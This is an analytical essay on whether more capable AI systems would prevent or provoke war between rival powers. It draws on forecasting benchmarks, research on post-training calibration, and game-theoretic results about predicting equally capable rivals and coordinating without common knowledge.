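Someone could believe that errors would disappear at the highest levels of capability and still expect a war before agents reach them. Clifton's points about early pressure and the order of capabilities support this view, since agents may be able to fight before they are able to verify. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. Going to war can be a gamble worth taking even if the war ends up leaving everyone worse off.

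*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models one way the transition could go wrong. State A is about to develop powerful AI that will give it a decisive strategic advantage. State B doesn't know whether A would use this advantage to violate its sovereignty, and must choose whether to start a preventive conflict. A therefore needs to show that it is willing to hold back, whereas a state in Fearon's signalling games tries to show that it is willing to fight.

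For example, suppose B expects 40 units from fighting now. Living beside A would give B 60 units if A is restrained and nothing if A is unrestrained. B should attack if it thinks the chance that A is unrestrained is above one in three. Both kinds of A would promise restraint, so B learns nothing from a promise alone. If B attacks and A is in fact restrained, misperception caused the war, and a reliable way for B to verify A's intentions would have prevented it.

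Drawing on later work by Fearon, Goldstein notes that rational sides may be able to keep bargaining through a gradual shift in power, which makes sudden jumps in AI capability especially dangerous. He proposes capping the growth of those capabilities. A cap would also give verification methods time to catch up, but if each new generation of systems brings new weapons and new ways to hide them, the dangerous transition might not end.

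### Where the positions divide

The theorems do not settle which position is right, because that depends on facts about AI systems and the people who use them:

- Do AI systems become better calibrated as they become more capable?
- Can a system judge the strength and resolve of an equally capable rival, even if it can't predict the rival's moves?
- When several peaceful settlements are possible, will capable systems make compatible demands?
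- Does greater capability do more for the side looking for secrets or for the side hiding them?
- Can opponents still build inputs that fool highly capable systems?
- How often will a dispute depend on weapons or situations that nobody has tested?
- Will governments and companies act on accurate estimates when they have them?
- Will separately built systems reason similarly enough to agree, without also sharing the same mistakes?
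- Will errors per decision fall faster than the number of decisions rises?
- How long will AI systems be able to start a destructive war before they can verify each other's claims and commitments?

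## How AI systems' errors have changed as the systems improved

AI systems have become much better at forecasting public events since 2024, and by the second half of 2026 the best of them were about as good as the best human forecasters. Calibration has improved less reliably, and some of the training that makes a model more accurate also makes it overconfident.

### Forecasts of public events

Researchers often measure forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI and human forecasters, converts this into an index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50 percent scores 50. Half its questions come from regularly updated data,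 such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and often concern one-off events.

In April 2026 the human comparison group still led on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8 for the best AI system, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. This group consisted of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. By August, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, put them at 75.6 and a system from the company Cassi AI at 76.6. (The superforecasters' score fell without any change in their forecasts, because ForecastBench rescales the index as its pool of questions changes.)

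In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, though the institute did not claim that any was better. It also warned that the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation because the human forecasts dated from 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that these superforecasters had rarely updated their forecasts and had worked largely alone, while superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection seems fair.

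Another complication is that, on market questions, the humans and many of the AI systems could see a recent market price. Dominus calculates that copying this price would score about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. ForecastBench's baseline models, which cannot search the news, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. A government trying to judge a rival's secret plans would often have no well-informed price to start from.

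The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate contest in which a team of the ten best AI bots competes against ten professional human forecasters, whose forecasts the bots cannot see. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score per question. Zero means the bots and humans did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Significant human lead? |
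|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The gap shrank unevenly. It was widest in mid-2025 and had nearly closed by the next comparison. The best individual humans still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring.

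An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions spanned about four months and covered subjects such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms describes such wins as "more like exhibition results".

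### Calibration before and after training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, hold conversations and solve problems. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on multiple-choice general knowledge questions before and after this further training. They grouped the models' answers by stated probability and checked how often the answers in each group were right. If answers given a probability of about 80 percent were right 65 percent of the time, that group would have a gap of about 15 points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

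Further training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format most users see added another 2.7 points. Yet in every model family, the larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one after training.

| Model family | Smaller model's calibration error, before → after | Larger model's calibration error, before → after |
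|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.6 → 16.7 | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3 | 4.3 → 24.2 | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 6.2 → 42.1 | 10.3 → 24.5 |

Two ways of making a model more accurate therefore had opposite effects. Further training made calibration worse, while greater size limited the damage.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) traces the damage to calibration back to what each stage of training rewards. In pretraining, if a sentence continues a certain way 70 percent of the time, a model scores best by giving that continuation a 70 percent probability. Later training often rewards only correct answers, so admitting doubt earns nothing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks have the same flaw. They give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

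Developers could instead reward models for stating their confidence accurately. Under the Brier score, for example, a model that is right 60 percent of the time receives an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60 percent confidence and 0.33 if it states 90 percent. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports experiments with small models, which were most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness and less so when it also scored their stated confidence. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a training method that improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The damage to calibration therefore seems to come from the choice of reward, not from capability itself. But most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading systems of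 2026, answering questions with known answers.

If each side's system overestimates its own side's chances, there may be no deal that both sides prefer to war, as in the earlier 100-unit example. But an error that both systems share need not prevent a deal. If both systems estimated A's chance of winning at 80 percent when the evidence supported 60, the two sides could still agree on a settlement.

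Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. The difference averaged between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. An AI system that had drawn up a war plan might therefore overestimate the plan's chances of success. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

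Another remedy is to correct a system's probabilities after it produces them. If events that a bot gives a 90 percent chance happen only 75 percent of the time, its operator can treat future forecasts of 90 percent as 75. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research, reports that such corrections improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The gain is small but shows that the bots were not perfectly calibrated. The method also needs many past forecasts of a similar kind, and there would be too few wars between AI-advised powers to provide them.

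### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two AI systems can make errors of the same average size for different reasons. Suppose rivals A and B each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and each asks an AI system about its own chance. A steady system always answers 70 percent, while an erratic one answers 30 percent half the time and 70 percent the other half. Every answer is wrong by 20 points, so the average squared error is 400 for both systems.

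The steady system's error is all bias, meaning the gap between its average answer and the truth. The erratic system's average answer is exactly right, so its error is all variance, the spread of its answers around their average. Most systems have some of each:

average squared error = bias² + variance

For example, a system that answers "50 percent" half the time and "70 percent" the other half averages 60 percent. Its bias is 10 and its variance is 100, so its mean squared error is 10² + 100 = 200.

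The difference matters in a dispute over 100 units where war costs each side 10. If both sides use steady systems, each demands 60 and they can never settle. If both use erratic systems whose errors are independent, they are unable to settle only when both systems answer 70, which happens one time in four. If each side averages four answers from its erratic system, that chance falls to about 3.5 percent (counting demands that add up to exactly 100 as a deal). Averaging doesn't change the steady systems' answers, so sides that use them still can't settle.

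In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this split in real models. They define incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the steady system and 1 for the erratic one. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a version of the formula designed for probabilities, but squared error gave similar results.

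Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning in every setting tested. Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty might have explained this. But among attempts at the same question, longer ones were substantially more incoherent even though their accuracy was similar. Yet giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A long attempt may therefore be a sign that a model is having difficulty, and the result does not imply that allowing more reasoning makes errors less consistent.

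Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend for the hardest questions as noisy. They found a clearer trend in an artificial task, where they trained models of different sizes to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the target, and their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

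Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, while a larger one has 10 and 15. Incoherence rises from 20 to 60 percent, even though bias and variance both fall and total error drops from 100 to 25. Two sides using the larger model would usually misjudge each other less, but their remaining mistakes would be harder to allow for. If B knows that A's system always overstates A's chances by 20 points, B can account for that when making an offer, but B cannot predict the next mistake of an erratic system.

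When Hägele and colleagues averaged many answers from o4-mini, variance fell as expected and bias did not change. A government can average a hundred forecasts of a war before deciding what to do, but averaging is much less useful once a system acts, because actions such as attacks often cannot be undone. Hägele and colleagues also expect bias to cause most of the error when developers reward the wrong behaviour. Training that rewards confident guessing may be an example, because it pushes a model's stated confidence in the same direction each time.

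### Predicting what other agents will do

Many forecasting questions depend on someone's decision. For example, in spring 2026 Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The bot team trailed the professionals by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, and led by 3.5 on numerical ones, though the samples were small. These categories mix decisions with other events, so the scores don't show whether the bots had become better at predicting people's decisions.

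According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times ran a narrower test that compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did about as well as the market, but its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent and the market in the low 90s, while the AI's forecast dipped below 90. Because the test covered only one AI system, it does not show whether more capable systems predict such decisions better. The Federal Reserve is also unusually easy to predict, because it explains its policy in public and generally tries not to surprise markets.

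A side considering a threat needs a conditional forecast, such as whether its rival would back down if threatened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement but think AI systems still trail the best superforecasters on these questions. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

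Forecasts of AI progress have been poor too. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. Some experts think these failures may be one large mistake repeated across related questions, while others suspect that historical rates are a poor guide in this field. If military strength comes to depend on AI, rivals will need these forecasts to judge the balance of power.

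Most forecasting questions also have no opponent trying to mislead the forecaster. A question about the spread of a hantavirus involves no such opponent, and hardly anyone plants news stories to make a bot misjudge the price of oil. A rival in a crisis might conceal its actions and plant misleading stories, and a system that reads everything in the news would read those stories too.

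## Predicting a counterpart as capable as oneself

More computing power and better reasoning don't guarantee that two equally capable systems can predict each other. A hurricane's path doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, but a rival acts partly on what it expects the forecaster to do, and it may be forecasting just as carefully.

### Two systems that try to run each other

The most direct way for A to predict B is to obtain B's program and run it. Suppose B needs 1,000 steps to reach a decision. If A runs B's program step by step and then chooses a response, A needs more than 1,000 steps. But if B decides by running A's program in full, B needs more steps than A. Each would have to do more computation than the other, which is impossible. Making both systems a million times faster doesn't solve this, because their computing power relative to each other stays the same.

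A might find a shortcut. If B's program spends a year on calculations and then makes peace whatever the result, A can learn this by reading the last line. But in some games no shortcut can work for both sides. In matching pennies, A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins if the choices match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose neither player randomises and both predict correctly. If A is going to choose heads, B foresees this and chooses tails. But A foresees that and chooses tails too, which contradicts the assumption that A would choose heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction.

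*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that two players with unlimited computing power and each other's source code still cannot predict each other by running that code. A would run B running A, and so on, and neither program would ever finish. The paper quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who wrote that a machine cannot predict its opponents perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

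Responding perfectly to B can be impossible even when B doesn't try to predict A. Suppose A chooses left or right in each round. After round n, B starts running program number n from a list of all computer programs, a few steps at a time. If the program ever stops and outputs 0, B punishes A if A chose left in round n. If it stops and outputs 1, B punishes A if A chose right. B's strategy is easy to program, but no program can respond to it optimally. Whatever program A uses, some program on the list computes what A will choose in the round when B starts running it, then outputs the number that makes B punish that choice. If A cares less about later rounds, it can still come close to the best response by running each program for a while and ignoring punishments too distant to matter.

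### Learning from a rival's past moves

Game theorists usually resolve the contradiction in matching pennies by letting the players randomise. If both toss a fair coin, neither can foresee the other's choice, but each can correctly predict that the other will choose heads with probability one half. A fairer question is therefore whether rivals can learn each other's probabilities by playing repeatedly.

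Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), proved that perfectly rational players sometimes cannot predict each other's behavior. In their games, neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. For example, A might value a match on heads at 1.03 and a match on tails at 0.97, while B knows only that both values are close to 1.

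A is then indifferent between heads and tails only if it thinks B will choose heads with probability exactly 0.485. If A is strictly rational, it chooses heads for certain when its forecast is 0.486 and tails for certain when it is 0.484. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories of play, so A's forecast can take at most about a million values. But A's tastes can fall anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that they make A exactly indifferent at one of those values is zero.

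The same applies to B, so the players almost never randomise. The contradiction then returns, because if both forecasts were nearly right, A would match B's choice while B avoided A's.

Foster and Young credit this argument, which covers players who care only about the current round, to the economist James Jordan. They extended it to players who also plan ahead but give later rounds at least slightly less weight. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. The payoffs vary by small random amounts fixed before play begins, and the players learn only from the actions they observe. Whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn, with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's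 forecasts never shrinks to zero.

An outside observer might still see regular patterns, since the overall frequencies of heads and tails can approach the equilibrium ones. A player can also have accurate beliefs about the range of opponents it might face, but Foster and Young show that even the best possible beliefs of this kind give poor predictions of almost every particular opponent. Good calibration across many rivals therefore does not ensure a good forecast of the one rival in a crisis.

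The result is weaker for other games. If the random variation in payoffs is normally distributed, it can occasionally be large enough to turn any game into one like matching pennies. Foster and Young therefore prove that prediction fails with positive probability in any finite game, but that probability may be tiny.

### Beliefs that leave room for the truth

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more hopeful result in 1993. They considered Bayesian players, who start with probabilities for the strategies their opponents might use and update them by the rules of probability. These players learn to predict each other if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give a positive probability, however small, to the strategy its counterpart actually follows.

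It is hard for two players who are learning about each other to each give some probability to the strategy the other is actually using. Suppose two players repeatedly play matching pennies, and each believes that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. Each keeps updating its estimate of the bias, and the best response to almost any estimate is to choose heads for certain or tails for certain, so the players' choices change as their estimates do. Neither player is tossing a coin with a fixed bias, so each has given zero probability to what the other is doing.

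*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategy to the players' beliefs does not fix the problem. If A adds B's real strategy to the list of strategies it considers possible, A's best strategy may change to one that is missing from B's list. If B then adds that strategy, B's best strategy may change too, and so on. The players need a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies on it.

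For some simple games, there is a list of strategies that contains a best response to any beliefs about which of them the opponent is using. One such game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The list consists of the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the other side defects, and then defect forever. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that if "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the list no longer contains a best response to every belief.

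The economist John Nachbar proved that the difficulty is general in games where a player with predictable moves would lose out. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his result as four conditions that no set of strategies can meet together:

- Each player learns to predict the others' actions.
- The set still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
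- For every randomising strategy in the set, there is also a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives at least some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly optimal response available in the set.

### A solution with a shared oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues avoided the regress with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a certain output, even if that program also consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other, which would make any definite answer wrong. In this case the oracle answers at random, so the program produces each output half the time and neither is more likely.

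Two players who use the oracle to find their best action in matching pennies each choose heads half the time, as the equilibrium requires. Their randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

In 2016, Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to build a set of strategies that contains every strategy a computer can carry out, along with the best responses of Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole set. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper, later found that it had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They gave a new proof that Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle come to play close to an equilibrium in any repeated game with known, computable payoffs, including matching pennies.

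They avoid Nachbar's result by dropping his condition about deterministic strategies. Their set contains a strategy that, in round n, does the opposite of what the nth program on a list would do. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on that list, so for each one there is at least one round in which the first strategy takes an action that the deterministic strategy would never take.

Foster and Young's result doesn't apply here, partly because a program must be able to compute the payoffs, which rules out varying them by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's answers also influence the players' forecasts enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value, so rational players can randomise.

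The restriction on payoffs seems mild for AI systems, which store numbers with limited precision. The shared oracle is a much stronger assumption. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Fallenstein and colleagues also show that for every equilibrium of a game, some oracle leads the players to that equilibrium. Players who share an oracle have therefore already agreed on which equilibrium to play, and rivals without common knowledge may have no way to reach that agreement.

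Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative to the oracle called the Reflective Universal Inductor, a prediction method for reasoning consistently about worlds that contain other agents using the same method. Their agents treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions as well as everyone else's, which helps them predict similar agents. The paper proves that the method exists and that these idealised agents come to predict each other consistently. But it describes robust learning among real AI systems with partly conflicting interests as unsolved, and says that the most impressive results so far come from purely competitive games or purely cooperative tasks.

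### Why "eventually" may be too late

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that get as close as desired to the oracle's. Leike and colleagues compare this to a calculation that one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. The answer is close to the oracle's if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. A government in a crisis could get an answer by its deadline without knowing whether to trust it.

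Kalai and Lehrer's result has a similar limit, because the players' forecasts eventually become accurate but can be seriously wrong first. Suppose A gives a 99 percent chance that B will always keep the peace and a 1 percent chance that B will keep it for 999 rounds and then attack, which is what B will actually do. Both possibilities begin with 999 peaceful rounds, so A still puts the chance of an attack at 1 percent just before it happens. A's beliefs contained a grain of truth, but its forecasts become perfect only after the attack has started a war.

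A good prior limits the total error. Meulemans and colleagues cite a bound proportional to the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the probability the prior initially gives the truth. The bound is only three times as high when w is one in a million as when w is one in a hundred. But the bound does not limit how much harm any single error does.

The players also learn only about situations they reach. Leike and colleagues note that agents in an unknown environment generally don't learn what would have happened if they had acted differently. Two powers that have been at peace for decades might predict each other's peaceful behaviour very well but have little idea how the other would respond to an attack.

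Their example of failed learning is a game of matching pennies in which neither player knows the rules. A repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while B always chooses heads and wins only a third of the time. B could win every round by choosing the opposite of A's move, but B never changes its play because it started out almost certain that doing so would lose it all future rewards.

Agents can escape this trap by experimenting. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues prove that agents using this method come to play close to an equilibrium even in an unknown game. But an experiment that tests whether a rival would retaliate may start the war the agent was trying to avoid.

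### Proving one fact about a rival

The main reply to all these results is that peace may not require a full prediction. A may need to know only that B will not attack unless A does, and it might be able to prove this without working out anything else about B.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) shows how programs that read each other's source code can cooperate. The simplest such program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so even a difference in an irrelevant comment prevents cooperation, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

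Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot instead. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. One might expect two FairBots to wait for each other and both defect, but they cooperate:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone who reads FairBot's code can therefore prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true".
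3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
4. P therefore has a proof, so both FairBots find it and cooperate.

The budget argument doesn't apply to FairBots because, unlike DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs, they don't have to run each other. FairBots can also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, and even when they use certain different systems of logic.

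FairBot cooperates even with programs that would cooperate with anyone, so it misses the chance to exploit them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators. If defecting means attacking, PrudentBot makes peace with rivals that would retaliate and attacks those that would not. These attacks involve no misprediction, and better prediction makes them easier.

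Cooperation by proof has several requirements:

- Each side must see the code that the other will really run, and neither can change its code afterwards.
- The formal system must be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which repeats the FairBot proof, states this assumption explicitly.
- Each side must search for long enough to find the proof.
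- A suitable proof must exist. Two peaceful programs will still defect against each other if their code is too complicated for either to prove anything useful about it.

Greater capability helps with the search for proofs. Barasz and colleagues explain that a version of FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length still works if the limit is high enough. But more capable systems may also have more complicated code, which could require longer proofs. Large neural networks are a particular problem because their behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights rather than written rules. Even with proof that a rival will cooperate, the two sides may still disagree about which division of a disputed territory counts as cooperation.

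### Agreeing on the odds without predicting the moves

Even without such proofs, two sides can agree about how a war would go when neither can predict the other's moves, like the evenly matched chess players mentioned earlier. Suppose A can attack in the north or the south, and B can guard only one of them. A's chance of winning is:

| | B guards the north | B guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks in the north | 40% | 80% |
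| A attacks in the south | 80% | 40% |

This is a game of matching pennies, because B wants to guard the place that A attacks and A wants to attack the other one. A can guarantee itself a 60 percent chance of winning by tossing a coin to choose its target, and B can hold A to 60 percent by tossing a coin to choose which place to guard. Both can therefore agree that A's chance is 60 percent without knowing where A would attack. If they dispute 100 units and each would lose 10 by fighting, the bargaining range again runs from 50 to 70.

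Suppose that each side is sure it can outguess the other. A expects to win 80 percent of the time and demands at least 70 units. B expects to hold A to 40 percent, so it demands at least 50. Their demands total 120 units, more than there is to divide, so no deal is possible. Overconfidence about predicting an equal causes the war. A side that understood why an equal is so hard to predict would be easier to settle with.

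The budget argument and the contradiction in matching pennies concern exact predictions of what a rival will do. Foster and Young's theorem concerns probabilities that players learn from each other's past actions, and it does not cover players who can read each other's code. None of these results prevents the two sides from agreeing on the 60 percent if they agree on the numbers in the table. They also do not explain the war in the earlier example, which happened because A did not know whether fighting would cost B 5 units or 30.

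The results apply more directly to bluffing. A wants to stand firm when B is bluffing and give way when B is serious, while B wants A to give way to its bluffs. If A always gives way, B should always bluff. But if most threats are bluffs, A should stand firm, and then B should stop bluffing. B's remaining threats are then serious, so A has a reason to give way again. As in matching pennies, no fixed pair of choices is stable, even if both sides' reasoning improves equally. As long as B can hide whether a threat is serious, A will sometimes stand firm against a real one, and the two sides will fight.

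## Coordination without common knowledge

Two sides can fail to make peace even when neither is bluffing and both want the same outcome. Standing down is often safe only if the other side does too, so each must be confident that the other will stand down, and that the other is confident as well. Better reasoning doesn't always provide this confidence, and sometimes removes it.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

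In a well-known computer science puzzle, two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the message reaches General B. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends back a confirmation. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge (B knows, A knows that B knows, and so on), but no number of levels is enough, so neither general attacks, even if the messenger gets through every time.

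Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack. If any plan could, there would be one that needed the fewest deliveries. In that plan, whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together, the receiver must attack even if the message doesn't arrive. The generals could therefore leave that message out, and the plan would work with fewer deliveries, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest. A plan with no deliveries can't work either, because B would never hear of the attack.

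Communication over a channel that may lose messages provably cannot create common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* explains that two generals need common knowledge to attack together, so if they rely on such a channel, they can rule out a lone attack only by never attacking.

The proof would also apply to cleverer generals, but it assumes that they demand certainty. If a 99.9 percent chance of delivery were enough, A could send ten messengers by different routes and attack. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that this chance is often hard to estimate, especially if messages can be delayed for any length of time. But many real decisions involve accepting some risk, so it matters whether coordination can also fail when certainty isn't required.

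### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a lack of common knowledge can prevent coordination. The game can be recast with two AI systems, A and B, that control forces on high alert. If conditions are safe and both systems stand down, each gains 10 units. A system that stands down alone, or in unsafe conditions, loses 20. A system that stays on alert neither gains nor loses anything.

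Only A can tell whether conditions are safe. If they are, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each system then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides what to do. Suppose that each message has a 1 percent chance of failing and that conditions are unsafe 51 percent of the time, the figure used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

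1. If conditions are unsafe, A stays on alert.
2. Suppose B receives nothing. Either conditions are unsafe (51 percent), or they are safe and A's message failed (0.49 percent). B is therefore about 99 percent sure that they are unsafe, and stays on alert.
3. Suppose A has sent one message and received no reply. Either A's message failed, which has probability e, or it arrived and B's reply failed, which has probability (1 − e)e. The chance that A's own message failed is therefore e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e), which is always above one half. Here it is 50.3 percent. If it did fail, B received nothing and is staying on alert. Even if B would stand down otherwise, A's average from standing down is at most 0.497 × 10 − 0.503 × 20, a loss of about 5. A stays on alert.
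4. Suppose B has sent one reply and heard nothing since. By the same calculation, B's reply probably failed. If so, A has sent one message without getting an answer and is staying on alert, so B does too.
5. The same argument applies to A's second message, B's second reply and every message after that.

The systems therefore never stand down. On average, they send about 100 messages before one fails, so both usually know that conditions are safe, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels.

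Coordination unravels only if the loss from standing down alone is at least about as large as the gain from standing down together. That seems likely when the forces on alert are preventing an attack. But if standing down together were worth 20 and standing down alone meant a loss of only 10, A could stand down whenever conditions were safe, and B could do so whenever it received a message.

### Why less reasoning can work better

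Suppose the two systems follow only the first few steps of this argument. Each stays on alert after one or two messages and stands down if its computer has sent at least three. In safe conditions they would stand down together 95 percent of the time, and A would stand down alone about 1 percent of the time. Both would do much better than two perfect reasoners, who always stay on alert.

Improving one system's reasoning could break this arrangement. If A reasoned better, it would notice that when its third message gets no reply, B has probably not received it and so won't stand down. A would then wait for a fourth message, which would give B a reason to wait longer too, and so on.

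Sending fewer messages also helps. If A sends a single message and B cannot reply, A can be 99 percent sure that B has received it. A then gets an average of 9.7 units by standing down, and B, if it has received the message, knows that A will stand down. But systems that can ask for confirmation may find it hard not to. *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination still fails with more realistic timing and more than two players, and may fail even when the players choose whether to communicate.

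### The fear of surprise attack

Coordination can fail even when no messages are lost. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder might shoot for fear that the burglar will shoot first, and the burglar might shoot because he suspects this fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He worried that in a nuclear stand-off, each side might start with a temptation to strike first that was too small to cause a war by itself, and that this temptation might grow as each allowed for the other's fear.

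The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel modelled this kind of fear in *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk* (2010). In a simplified version with a single decision, A's payoffs are as follows, and B's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10 | −20 |
| A strikes | x | −10 |

If the value of a successful first strike, x, is common knowledge, peace is possible whenever x is below 10. Now suppose each side has its own estimate of x, which is very slightly off.

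A side whose estimate is above 10 strikes, because striking is better whatever the other side does. Suppose A's estimate is just below 10. B's estimate is about as likely to be above A's as below it, so there is almost an even chance that it is above 10 and B will strike. Holding back then gives A an average of about −5, while striking gives it about 0, so A strikes. B can work this out, so B should strike at slightly lower estimates too, and then so should A. This continues until x is about 0, where striking averages −5, the same as holding back.

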